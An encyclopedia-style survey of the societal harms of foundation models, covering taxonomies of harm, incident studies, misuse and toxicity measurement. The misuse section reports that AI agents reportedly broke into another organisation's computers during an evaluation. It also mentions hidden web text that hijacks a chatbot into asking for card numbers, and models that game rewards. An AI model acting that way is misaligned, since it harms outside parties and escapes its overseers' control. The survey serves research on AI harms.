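# Societal Harms of Foundation Models: Toxic Output, Misuse, Shared Failures and Concentrated Power

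## What foundation models are and how they reach people

Foundation models are large artificial intelligence (AI) models that serve as the starting point for many applications. A company or research group trains such a model once, at great expense, on a broad collection of data such as text and pictures from the internet. The same organisation or others then adapt it to particular jobs, such as summarising documents or writing computer code. The best known are general-purpose language models, which work mainly with text. The chatbot ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on them. Since 2021, researchers have increasingly studied how foundation models can harm society through abusive output, deliberate misuse, failures shared by many services, and the concentration of power in the few companies able to build them.

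Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred people at Stanford University. They define it as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of later tasks. A program trained only on chest X-rays to detect pneumonia falls outside the definition, however large it is. They considered "language model" but found it too narrow, since models of images or protein sequences can also qualify. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the model is unfinished. To them, "foundation" also suggested something that a whole building's safety depends on, and they added that they could not yet tell whether this foundation was trustworthy.

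OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure may count some people more than once, because the counting method its researchers described in 2025 relies on log-ins and browser cookies, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Radar Digital also reported that by December 2026 companies were using AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet and to turn thousands of scientific papers into code that a computer can verify.

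### Pretraining and adaptation

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Suppose the text is "The nurse checked the patient's". Before training, the model spreads its probability more or less evenly over tens of thousands of words. If the next word was actually "pulse", the training software computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "pulse". A probability of 5% gives a penalty of about 3.0, and a probability of 50% gives only about 0.7. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text.

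Predicting text well takes more than grammar. To continue "The capital of Kenya is", a model needs to have learned that the capital is Nairobi. To predict how a film review ends, it helps to have picked up whether the reviewer liked the film. The model learns such facts and habits in training, without anyone writing them in, because they make its predictions more accurate. It learns insults and stereotypes for the same reason wherever the training text contains them.

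This first and most costly stage is pretraining. It needs no human labelling because the correct answers come from the text itself, which researchers call self-supervised learning. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, was trained with a variant in which the model fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. Earlier image-recognition models had learned from photographs that people labelled by hand, and the cost of labelling limited how much data was practical to use. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the jump in scale that followed to abundant unlabelled data, faster chips and the Transformer, a network design that lets those chips do much of the work in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion.

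A freshly pretrained model is awkward to use. Someone who pastes in an article and asks for a summary may get another paragraph of the article instead. Adaptation makes the model useful through further training on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), written instructions that accompany each request (prompting), or ordinary software around the model, such as rules and filters.

Imagine one pretrained model in the hands of three organisations:

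- A news agency fine-tunes it on a few thousand articles paired with summaries by its editors, and has a summariser.
- A software company fine-tunes it on sample conversations, adds standing instructions about tone, and installs a filter that blocks abusive replies. It has a chatbot.
- A recruitment agency does no training at all. Its staff write a prompt that contains a job description and an applicant's CV and asks for a score out of ten, and they add a rule that drops everyone below six. They have a hiring filter.

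All of these systems run on the same pretrained parameters or on slightly altered copies of them. None of the three organisations chose the text used to train those parameters.

### What one model for many tasks offers

Foundation models appeal to the recruitment agency because a few paragraphs of instructions replaced what would once have been a research project. Before foundation models, specialists in language software designed a separate system for each task, often a chain of smaller programs that each handled one step. Bommasani and colleagues report that a lightly adapted foundation model greatly outperformed such systems on the vast majority of tasks. On a New York State science exam for eighth-grade pupils, the best system of 2018 scored 73.1%, and an adapted foundation model scored 91.6% a year later.

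The saving in data matters most where labeling requires experts whose time is expensive. A hospital or a legal-aid office can rarely pay doctors or lawyers to annotate a hundred thousand documents, but it may manage a few hundred. Reuse can also offset the resources spent on pretraining if a model is used for enough tasks. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" estimates, in an illustrative calculation, that BERT would save energy overall only after about 80 tasks, compared with training a new model from scratch for each one.

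Languages with little written material could also benefit. Most of the world's more than 6,000 languages have too little available text to train a large model. Fula, a West African language, has over 65 million speakers but almost no resources for language software. Developers can work around this shortage by training one model on many languages, so that patterns learned from languages with more text carry over to those with less. GShard, a large translation model, improved most over single-language systems in the languages with the least data.

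How far this goes is less certain. The multilingual models of 2021 each covered about 100 languages and worked best in languages similar to those with the most training text. Bommasani and colleagues warn that each language in a model leaves fewer parameters for the others. Use of AI also remains uneven. According to Microsoft figures reported by IT之家, 28.8% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the "Global South", and the gap was widening. Those figures do not separate the effect of language from that of income or internet access.

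### From data to deployment

Bommasani and colleagues trace how a foundation model comes to affect people through five stages: data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment.

Almost everybody takes part in data creation. People write emails and articles, post photographs, and record measurements such as genomes or satellite images. All of this material has an owner, and somebody made it for a purpose that usually had nothing to do with training a model. In data curation, teams at the builder, or outside groups that assemble datasets, decide what to collect and throw away. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" stresses that there is no neutral way to do this, since even the most permissive copy of the internet involves selection and filtering. It also says that AI researchers undervalue curation compared with training, the stage at which the builder runs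 the pretraining described above.

The organisation that builds a foundation model can adapt it for a particular use, or a different organisation can. OpenAI adapted GPT-3 into Codex, a model for computer code, and GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, then built its coding assistant Copilot on Codex. Much of the protection against harm belongs at the adaptation stage, where developers can restrict what a system may output, add a classifier that catches toxic language, or check answers against trusted documents. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore accepts that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable in a well-guarded application.

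Direct effects on society begin with deployment, when the adapted system is released to users. Careful deployers release it to a small fraction of users first, then gradually add more while they watch for problems. People can be affected without signing up for anything new or knowing that a foundation model is involved. By 2021, for example, Google was using BERT as one of the signals behind its search engine, which had 4 billion users.

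People therefore supply the data at one end of the path and receive the benefit or harm at the other. They are often different people, and neither group need be customers of the company that built the model. An applicant rejected by the hiring filter never agreed to anything with that company, and neither did the strangers from whose old forum posts the model learned what a good CV sounds like. Collecting data raises questions about ownership and consent, while deployment raises questions about fair treatment and redress. Asking whether a model is ethical without naming a stage mixes these questions. The two ends are also connected, because systems in use change what people write, and some of that writing becomes training data for later models.

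One company may control every stage after data creation, or a different organization may control each one. Researchers and engineers who work only on training cannot know what others will build with the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* advises them to "Think ecosystem, act model" by testing the model on a representative set of likely uses and publishing the results, much as makers of metals and plastics issue data sheets. An engineer can work out from a data sheet whether a steel beam will hold, but the harm a language model does depends heavily on who uses it and on whom. According to the paper, nobody can fully assess a model's harms without knowing how it will be deployed.

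### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues sum up the significance of foundation models in two words, "emergence" and "homogenization". Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training rather than explicit design. Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods and, eventually, the same few models.

For decades before foundation models, AI systems had been learning more from data and sharing more of their methods. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to solve a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples, and one standard algorithm could serve many applications. From about 2010, with deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), experts no longer had to tell a vision program which edges and textures to look for. The network found useful features by itself, and one network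 design could serve many purposes. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge, and applications share the trained model itself.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" gives in-context learning as its main example of an emergent ability. A user can show GPT-3 a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and the model will usually continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do this, and the ability had not been anticipated. The paper also describes homogenization. By 2021, almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5, so any improvement or bias in one of those models could spread across the whole field.

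Either property might be manageable alone, but the combination is worrying. Engineers could test a well-understood shared component once and trust it everywhere, as they do with standard bolts, and a poorly understood model that served a single application would cause problems only there. Since a foundation model's abilities were never specified, its builder has no specification to check it against and does not know all of its flaws. Because many systems depend on the model, those unknown flaws may turn up in hospitals, courts and schools at the same time. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" calls rapid homogenization under these conditions "risky business" and treats reducing that risk as the field's central challenge.

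I would not take one step of this argument for granted.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" says in its introduction that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its foundation. But its chapter on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) concedes that nobody knows how far the adapted versions of one model share the same inner workings. If they share a great deal, a flaw spreads widely, but researchers only need to find it once. Otherwise, failures may coincide less often, but someone has to examine each system separately. Later researchers have measured how often systems with a common model fail together.

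### Flaws in the model and harms in the system

The inheritance of flaws is also hard to judge because a flaw in a model harms no one until the model is used. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish intrinsic biases, which are properties of the foundation model, from extrinsic harms, which people experience in a particular application.

Suppose the pretraining text mentions male managers far more often than female ones. A researcher can detect the resulting bias in the model before it harms anyone, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she" after a sentence about a manager. In the news agency's summariser, the bias may have no effect for months and then turn a female chief executive into "he". In the hiring filter, it may take a point off the score of every woman who applies for a management post, and those whose scores fall below the cut-off of six as a result are rejected.

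Stereotypes of this sort are a form of misrepresentation. The Stanford paper also describes underrepresentation, as when curators filter out text containing words for LGBTQ+ identities and later systems handle such text badly, and overrepresentation, as when a model treats an English-speaking outlook as the default. The resulting harms range from insults in a chatbot's replies to worse performance for some groups. Their seriousness depends on the setting. Speech recognition that handles African American English poorly is an annoyance in a voice assistant, but it can keep someone from getting a job if an employer uses it to transcribe interviews.

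Bias in a foundation model does not reliably predict harm. A good filter may stop a biased model from hurting anyone, and a recruitment agency can introduce a new prejudice into a fairly even-handed model by fine-tuning it on the agency's own past decisions. The paper acknowledges that the relationship between bias and harm needs much more study and that existing methods for measuring or reducing intrinsic bias are brittle. A good score on a bias test of the model therefore does not show that the hiring filter is fair, and a fair hiring filter is little evidence that the chatbot is fair.

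Responsibility is hard to assign. A rejected applicant can complain to the recruitment agency, which can change its prompt or its cut-off. But if the cause lies in the pretraining data, only the model's builder can remove it at the source. The complaint then has to pass back through organisations that have never dealt with the applicant and may be unable to tell which stage was at fault.

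## How the harms are classified

The kind of harm the rejected applicant has suffered partly determines whether to complain to the recruitment agency or to the model's builder. Three groups of researchers published classifications of such harms in 2021. The classifications include many of the same harms but group them by different principles, and the choice of principle affects which harms are left out.

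### Three classifications from 2021

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big, and traced the effects of their growth. Larger models use more energy and money. The team cited an estimate that one training procedure, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Larger models also need more text than anyone can inspect, and web text overrepresents dominant views. The team worried that growth was narrowing research as well, because the effort to beat standard tests left less time for other ways of building language software. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited the language model BERT.

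"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" last considers the harms to readers. It calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because the model strings words together by probability without access to their meaning, and people supply the meaning themselves. The paper reproduces GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. The answer is a long paragraph of dates, ranks and postings in the tone of a reference book. People may trust a machine too readily when it produces text like this, and others may exploit that trust. These harms do not depend on whether machines understand language, since a convincing but false biography misleads its readers either way.

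Bommasani and colleagues divided their chapters on society by field: inequity and fairness, misuse, environment, law, economics, and the ethics of scale. A different team wrote each chapter, so the same harm can appear in several of them. For example, the economics chapter discusses concentrated power in terms of who owns data and models. The ethics chapter adds the worry that governments which adopt foundation models will hand decisions about public services to companies.

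Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, paid more attention to how each harm arises. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind. They listed 21 risks in six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (four risks) come largely from training text that contains harmful language and overrepresents some groups.
- Information hazards (three) are leaks of private data or correct guesses at it. They come from private data in the training text and from the model's ability to draw inferences.
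- Misinformation harms (three) come partly from statistical methods that are poorly suited to telling true statements from false ones.
- Malicious uses (four) come from users or product developers who set out to cause harm.
- Human-computer interaction harms (three) come from chatbots that seem human, which people may trust too much or tell too much.
- Automation, access and environmental harms (four) come from wide use of language models across the economy. They include worse jobs and losses for creative workers.

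Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrated it with an invented conversation. They looked for the origin of each risk because it often suggests a remedy. For example, a developer can reduce leaks of private data by removing that data from the training text, though restricting access to the model may also help. They also warned that reducing one harm can worsen another, since measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups.

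| Harm | Bender and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic generation | A result of training on web text | "Abuse", under inequity and fairness | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
| Misuse | One of the risks of fluent text | A chapter of its own | Malicious uses |
| Homogenization | No category; the closest is the spread of dominant views | Ethics of scale | No category |
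| Concentration | No category; the closest is unequal access to costly research | Economics, and ethics of scale | No category; the closest is unequal access to benefits |
| Privacy | Models that reveal memorised text | Security and privacy (a technical chapter), with surveillance under ethics of scale | Information hazards |
| Environment | The first risk discussed | A chapter of its own | Automation, access and environmental harms |
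| Jobs | No category | Economics | Automation, access and environmental harms |

Homogenization and concentration have a clear place only in the Stanford chapters, probably because neither is a property of one model's output. An invented conversation can show a chatbot insulting someone or leaking an address, but not that ten employers rely on the same model or that only a few companies could have built it. Weidinger and colleagues considered only harms from operating a language model, and Bender and colleagues only harms from making models larger, so both groups could be thorough and still miss harms that arise from the market.

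### What counts as misuse

Bommasani and colleagues define misuse as cases where people use foundation models "as they are intended to be used", such as for writing text, but the models' capabilities "are intentionally leveraged to cause harm" to individuals or whole populations. They place misuse between inequity, where a model can cause harm without anyone's bad intentions, and security, where bad actors exploit a model's unintended abilities or weaknesses. The classification therefore depends on whether somebody meant to cause harm and whether the model was doing what its makers designed it to do.

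Suppose a political consultant asks a chatbot for a news report about a candidate's arrest, knowing that no arrest took place, and publishes the result. This is clearly misuse, because the consultant intends harm and the model is producing fluent text, as it normally does. But a teacher preparing a lesson on false news could type the same request and receive the same article. A filter that checks only the request and the reply cannot reliably identify misuse, because misuse depends on what the person plans to do.

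If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund and receives a racial slur, the harm is not misuse, because nobody intended it, even if the shop tested the chatbot carelessly. Bommasani and colleagues would classify the slur as abuse, which they place under inequity, while Weidinger and colleagues would classify it as toxic language.

Hijacking a chatbot falls under security. An attacker might plant hidden text on a web page so that a chatbot reading the page starts asking customers for their card numbers. Like the consultant, the attacker intends harm, but causes it by making the system do something its makers never wanted. Bommasani and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which a single string of text, added to any input, could make models such as GPT-2 produce a passage chosen in advance.

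The word "intended" is harder to interpret in less clear-cut cases. The phrase "as they are intended to be used" makes sense only if it refers to a model's general function, such as producing text. A builder's acceptable use policy, which sets binding rules on what people may not do with its model, will normally forbid fraud. If the phrase meant "for purposes the builder permits", writing a fraudulent email would not count as misuse, and the category would be almost empty.

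Misuse is still hard to separate from security problems, because many of a foundation model's abilities emerge unplanned from training. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, learned detailed facial features during training. OpenAI's documentation rules out using it for facial recognition, but other people can adapt it to do that. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this example in their security chapter and then refer the reader to the chapter on misuse. Someone who used CLIP to track a former partner would be exploiting an ability OpenAI did not intend to create, but would also be using the model for something it does well.

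An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself. An agent might break into another organisation's computers during a job that its user gave it in good faith. According to the evaluator METR, OpenAI's agents did this to the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. This is not misuse, because no person meant harm. It doesn't match the description of security either, because the weaknesses exploited were in the other organisation's computers, not in the agent. The description of inequity as "harm without bad intentions" fits literally, but the chapter on inequity is about unjust treatment of people.

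Bommasani and colleagues do discuss the underlying problem, in a technical chapter on AI safety. They warn that a model may come to pursue goals without being trained to, and that a system rewarded for a score may find an unforeseen and harmful way to raise it. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on capabilities they expected to be several years away, and those years have now passed. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) places such a case under AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. Its scheme also lets a coder name an AI system as the cause and mark the result as intentional, which means that it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, with or without malice.

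### Harms in the incident records

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, compared categories like these with real incidents. They combined two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and manually selected 499 incidents in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and every contributing failure. If a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the advice had been wrong.

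Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, or about 40%, more than any other failure. Problems with how developers collected and used data contributed to 86 incidents, and false statements that a system presented as fact contributed to 56. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft (108 incidents), followed by political manipulation (95). Toxic content accounted for 48 incidents, about a quarter as many as malicious use.

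Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. These victims were most often individuals, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person. Harms to autonomy, which include impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, fell on people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. False statements were the main harm to users. A builder that tests only whether its model gives users accurate and polite answers will therefore miss much of the recorded harm. Li and colleagues also see a failure of accountability, because users benefit at little risk to themselves while bystanders who never chose to take part are harmed.

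Failures also differed by type of output. Malicious use was the leading failure for images, audio and video, while false statements were prominent in the 219 incidents involving text. Weidinger and colleagues had set aside risks that depend on combining language with other media, which now looks like a serious omission. Li and colleagues also had to add a harm they had not found in earlier lists, "overburdening ecosystems". It covers cases such as magazines that closed their submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed their editors. They counted 26 such incidents.

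None of these figures measures how common a harm is in the world. Journalists and volunteers report what is striking and easy to understand, so deepfakes are probably overrepresented. Companies have little reason to publicise faults in their own products, and employees who use AI against the rules keep quiet about it. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up slowly. Li and colleagues found only two incidents of environmental harm and one of job loss, but these counts largely reflect the method and are little evidence of how much AI affects the environment or employment.

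The same limit applies especially to homogenization and concentration. If ten employers reject an applicant on the advice of the same model, the applicant has no way of knowing it, and newspapers have no event to report. Slow harms to users, such as dependence on chatbots or declining skills, are also missing from the record. If these harms turn out to be large, the finding that most victims are bystanders could change.

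That finding is also complicated by an earlier study, Velázquez and colleagues (2024), which Li and colleagues discuss. It classified 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and, by their account, found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system, mostly without malice. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to real differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, since faking a voice requires generative AI. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so some of the difference may come from the method.

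### What developers and researchers list

Slattery and colleagues compiled what is usually called the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks that researchers and institutions foresee, whereas incident records cover what people noticed afterwards. They found 74 documents that propose classifications of AI risk, through a systematic search and experts' suggestions, and extracted 1,725 entries. They sorted the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, using a scheme from Weidinger and colleagues to which they added a domain for the safety and failures of AI systems.

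The documents covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. A company that uses a single published list as its checklist is therefore likely to miss most of them. The repository covers toxic content, misuse and the centralization of power, but it has no subdomain devoted to many systems failing together because they share a model. Two of the three classifications from 2021 had the same gap. The repository also doesn't estimate how likely or severe any risk is.

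*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares an earlier, 967-entry version of the repository with the AI Incident Database and with model cards from Hugging Face. The database held 869 incidents by January 2025. Model cards are pages where developers describe their models. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the blank template. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks in the remaining sections, and checked samples by hand. GPT-4o's classifications matched their own for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

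Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxicity (44% of mentions) and technical failure (37%). Those categories made up 27% and 24% of incidents. The other categories compare as follows:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
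| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, perhaps because these depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict. For developers, the evidence on malicious use is strong, since the gap between 4% and 22% is large. However, Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the developers' column partly reflects a few much-copied cards. Many of these developers also adapt other people's models and may have inherited the text.

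The case against researchers is weaker, because 17% is not far below 22% and a share of entries in a repository reflects how finely people divide a subject. Researchers give more attention to inequality, environmental damage and loss of control over decisions, slow harms that incident databases tend to miss. Rao and colleagues accept this and call the researchers' emphasis forward-looking. The comparison covers all AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. This broader scope may help explain why malicious use has a smaller share than in the study of generative systems.

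### Disputes over the framing

Some of the disagreement is about words. "Foundation" can sound like praise because people build on foundations that are sound, and a company whose product carries the name gains some of that credit. But the definition of a foundation model doesn't require it to be sound. Bommasani and colleagues meant the name partly as a warning, writing that "poorly-constructed foundations are a recipe for disaster", though few people who hear the term will have read that explanation. "Stochastic parrot", by contrast, sounds disparaging. Weidinger and colleagues avoided the problem by writing only about "language models".

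A more important objection is that the term "misuse" moves blame from builders to users. When a company calls a fake nude image misuse, it draws attention to the person who made the image and away from whoever released the tool without safeguards. The incident figures can reinforce this. Li and colleagues attributed failures to use in 301 incidents and to release in only 9, but they looked for the failures closest to the harm. Because the user nearly always acts last, such a count will seldom include a decision the builder made a year earlier.

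None of the groups concludes that users alone are responsible. Weidinger and colleagues include product developers among those who may act maliciously. Bommasani and colleagues want companies that offer these models to detect misuse as well as forbid it in their terms. Li and colleagues found that the fake-nude tools whose underlying model they could identify ran on openly released models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. They argue that builders will need outside incentives or enforcement before they protect bystanders. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats "misuse" as a verdict on responsibility, because the definition covers only what the user intended, not who could have prevented the harm.

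Michael Lissack, in a 2021 response to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that Bender and colleagues recited harms as if benefits did not matter. They do mention benefits, including technology designed for marginalized communities, but they give figures for carbon emissions and financial cost and no comparable figures for benefits. They argue that adding up risks and benefits would mislead, because the two "do not accrue to the same people". They ask whether it is fair that residents of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, should suffer the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi, their language.

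That is a good reason to ask who gains and who loses, but the gains should still be counted. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, saying that a full ethical evaluation would need a separate analysis of benefits. The environment chapter by Bommasani and colleagues comes closer to what Lissack wanted. It proposes adding up a model's social and environmental benefits, subtracting the energy use, carbon emissions and secondary damage, and considering a more efficient model, or none, if the result is negative. Incident databases cannot help with this calculation because they don't record benefits, such as a doctor catching a patient's illness in time.

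The widest dispute is over catastrophic risks. Li and colleagues describe a growing divide between people who prioritize existential threats, which could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, and people who prioritize harms that have already happened. Those focused on existing harms fear that speculation draws money and political attention away from today's victims. Those focused on existential threats reply that the disasters that matter most won't appear in any incident record until it is too late. Bommasani and colleagues grant that catastrophic risks may be far more speculative than misuse, but consider them far greater in magnitude.

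The published lists show little sign that either concern has displaced the other. Over 75% of the documents Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered AI system safety, and over 75% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm. This is weak evidence, because a list can add one harm without dropping another. Money and regulators' time are limited, and none of these studies measured how they are divided.

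Present and catastrophic harms are also not entirely separate. Li and colleagues argue that present harms can accumulate into more severe ones. Bommasani and colleagues describe a more direct link through homogenization. If several critical services and their backups all ran on the same foundation model, one fault could disable them together. Dependence on a shared model might lead to a job applicant being rejected everywhere at once, and in a power grid or a weapons system it could cause a catastrophe.

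## Toxic generation

Toxic generation is a model's production of hateful, abusive or threatening language. It should be easier to count than many of the other harms in these classifications, because researchers can run a model thousands of times and score its output. But the software that scores the output makes mistakes, and developers have built some of those mistakes into their methods for reducing toxicity.

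### From web text to a toxic sentence

Bender and colleagues trace the problem to who writes on the internet. GPT-2's training text came from pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people away from the large sites. In several documented cases, Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the senders.

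Crawling narrows the range of voices again. A crawler finds pages by following links, so it is less likely to reach a blog that few other sites link to, such as one where older people discuss age discrimination. Developers then filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI started from a much larger crawl and kept the pages that most resembled its earlier Reddit-based collection. C4, another large collection of web text, excludes every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but it also removes pages where gay men use a word like "twink" about themselves, and it doesn't catch contempt expressed in ordinary words.

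Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. They infer this from who takes part online. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used an automatic classifier to estimate that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic, compared with 2.1% in a public imitation of it. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also appeared in Reddit communities that the site later banned or restricted. Other researchers have estimated that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive, so GPT-2's training text was somewhat worse than the web in general.

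Even if only a few percent of the training text is abusive, the model will learn to produce abuse, because of how pretraining penalises it. Suppose that one in twenty sentences beginning "People like her are" ends in an insult. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the model does best by giving insults a probability of 5%. If it gave them zero, the penalty for the first insult in the training text would be infinite. When the finished model writes, the software picks words at random according to these probabilities, so about one continuation in twenty will be abusive.

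The probability of each word also depends on all the text before it. Insults cluster in angry threads, so an insult in the prompt makes another one more likely. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model from Google, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of its prompts.

A harmless prompt makes toxic output less likely but does not rule it out. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every unmodified model they tested to produce at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or ended with words such as "full of". On the web, these often lead into angry speech or a crude idiom. Even CTRL, which users can set to write like Wikipedia, was nearly as toxic in that mode as the other models when given a prompt to continue.

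### How researchers measure it

To build their test, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages and cut each in half. A model then continued the first half by up to 20 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This produced millions of continuations, too many to read, so the team used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.5 as toxic. Their own judgments agreed with Perspective API on 88% of a sample of web documents and 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output.

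A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team drew 25 continuations per prompt and reported two figures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst output tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

If each continuation of a prompt has probability p of being toxic, the chance that at least one of k continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of toxicity per continuation therefore has about a 22% chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25 continuations. *GLaM* describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as likely to be very problematic for applications.

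| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.49 | 44% | 82% |

GPT-3's 50% is the share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation, not the share of continuations that were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 2.7% of continuations would be toxic. Prompts differ in risk, so the average rate must be higher, because a few very risky prompts produce many toxic continuations but each prompt counts only once toward the 50%.

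The prompts were also unusually provocative. Gehman and colleagues picked equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the first halves, which served as the prompts, did. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts were therefore the openings of sentences that the classifier had scored as toxic overall. This makes the prompts useful for stress-testing a model but poorly suited to estimating what an ordinary user would see.

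The toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one continuation of a prompt is toxic, also depends on the number of samples. For one slow detoxification method, the team drew only 10 continuations per prompt. If each continuation had a 1% chance of being toxic, drawing 10 instead of 25 would alone cut the toxicity probability from 22% to under 10%.

### The classifier behind the numbers

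Perspective became the standard instrument well beyond this test. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. A Jigsaw manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

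Researchers already struggled to compare results over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. When another team rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2023, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. A model could look better than an older rival just because its builder had tested it later.

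Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments half of which were toxic, a much larger share than in real text. If 2 texts in 100 are toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, then by Bayes's rule a text with a score of 0.9 has only about a 16% probability of being toxic.

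Perspective's errors affect some groups and languages more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective has also overrated the toxicity of African-American English and German, while missing hate that depends on background knowledge. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training comments.

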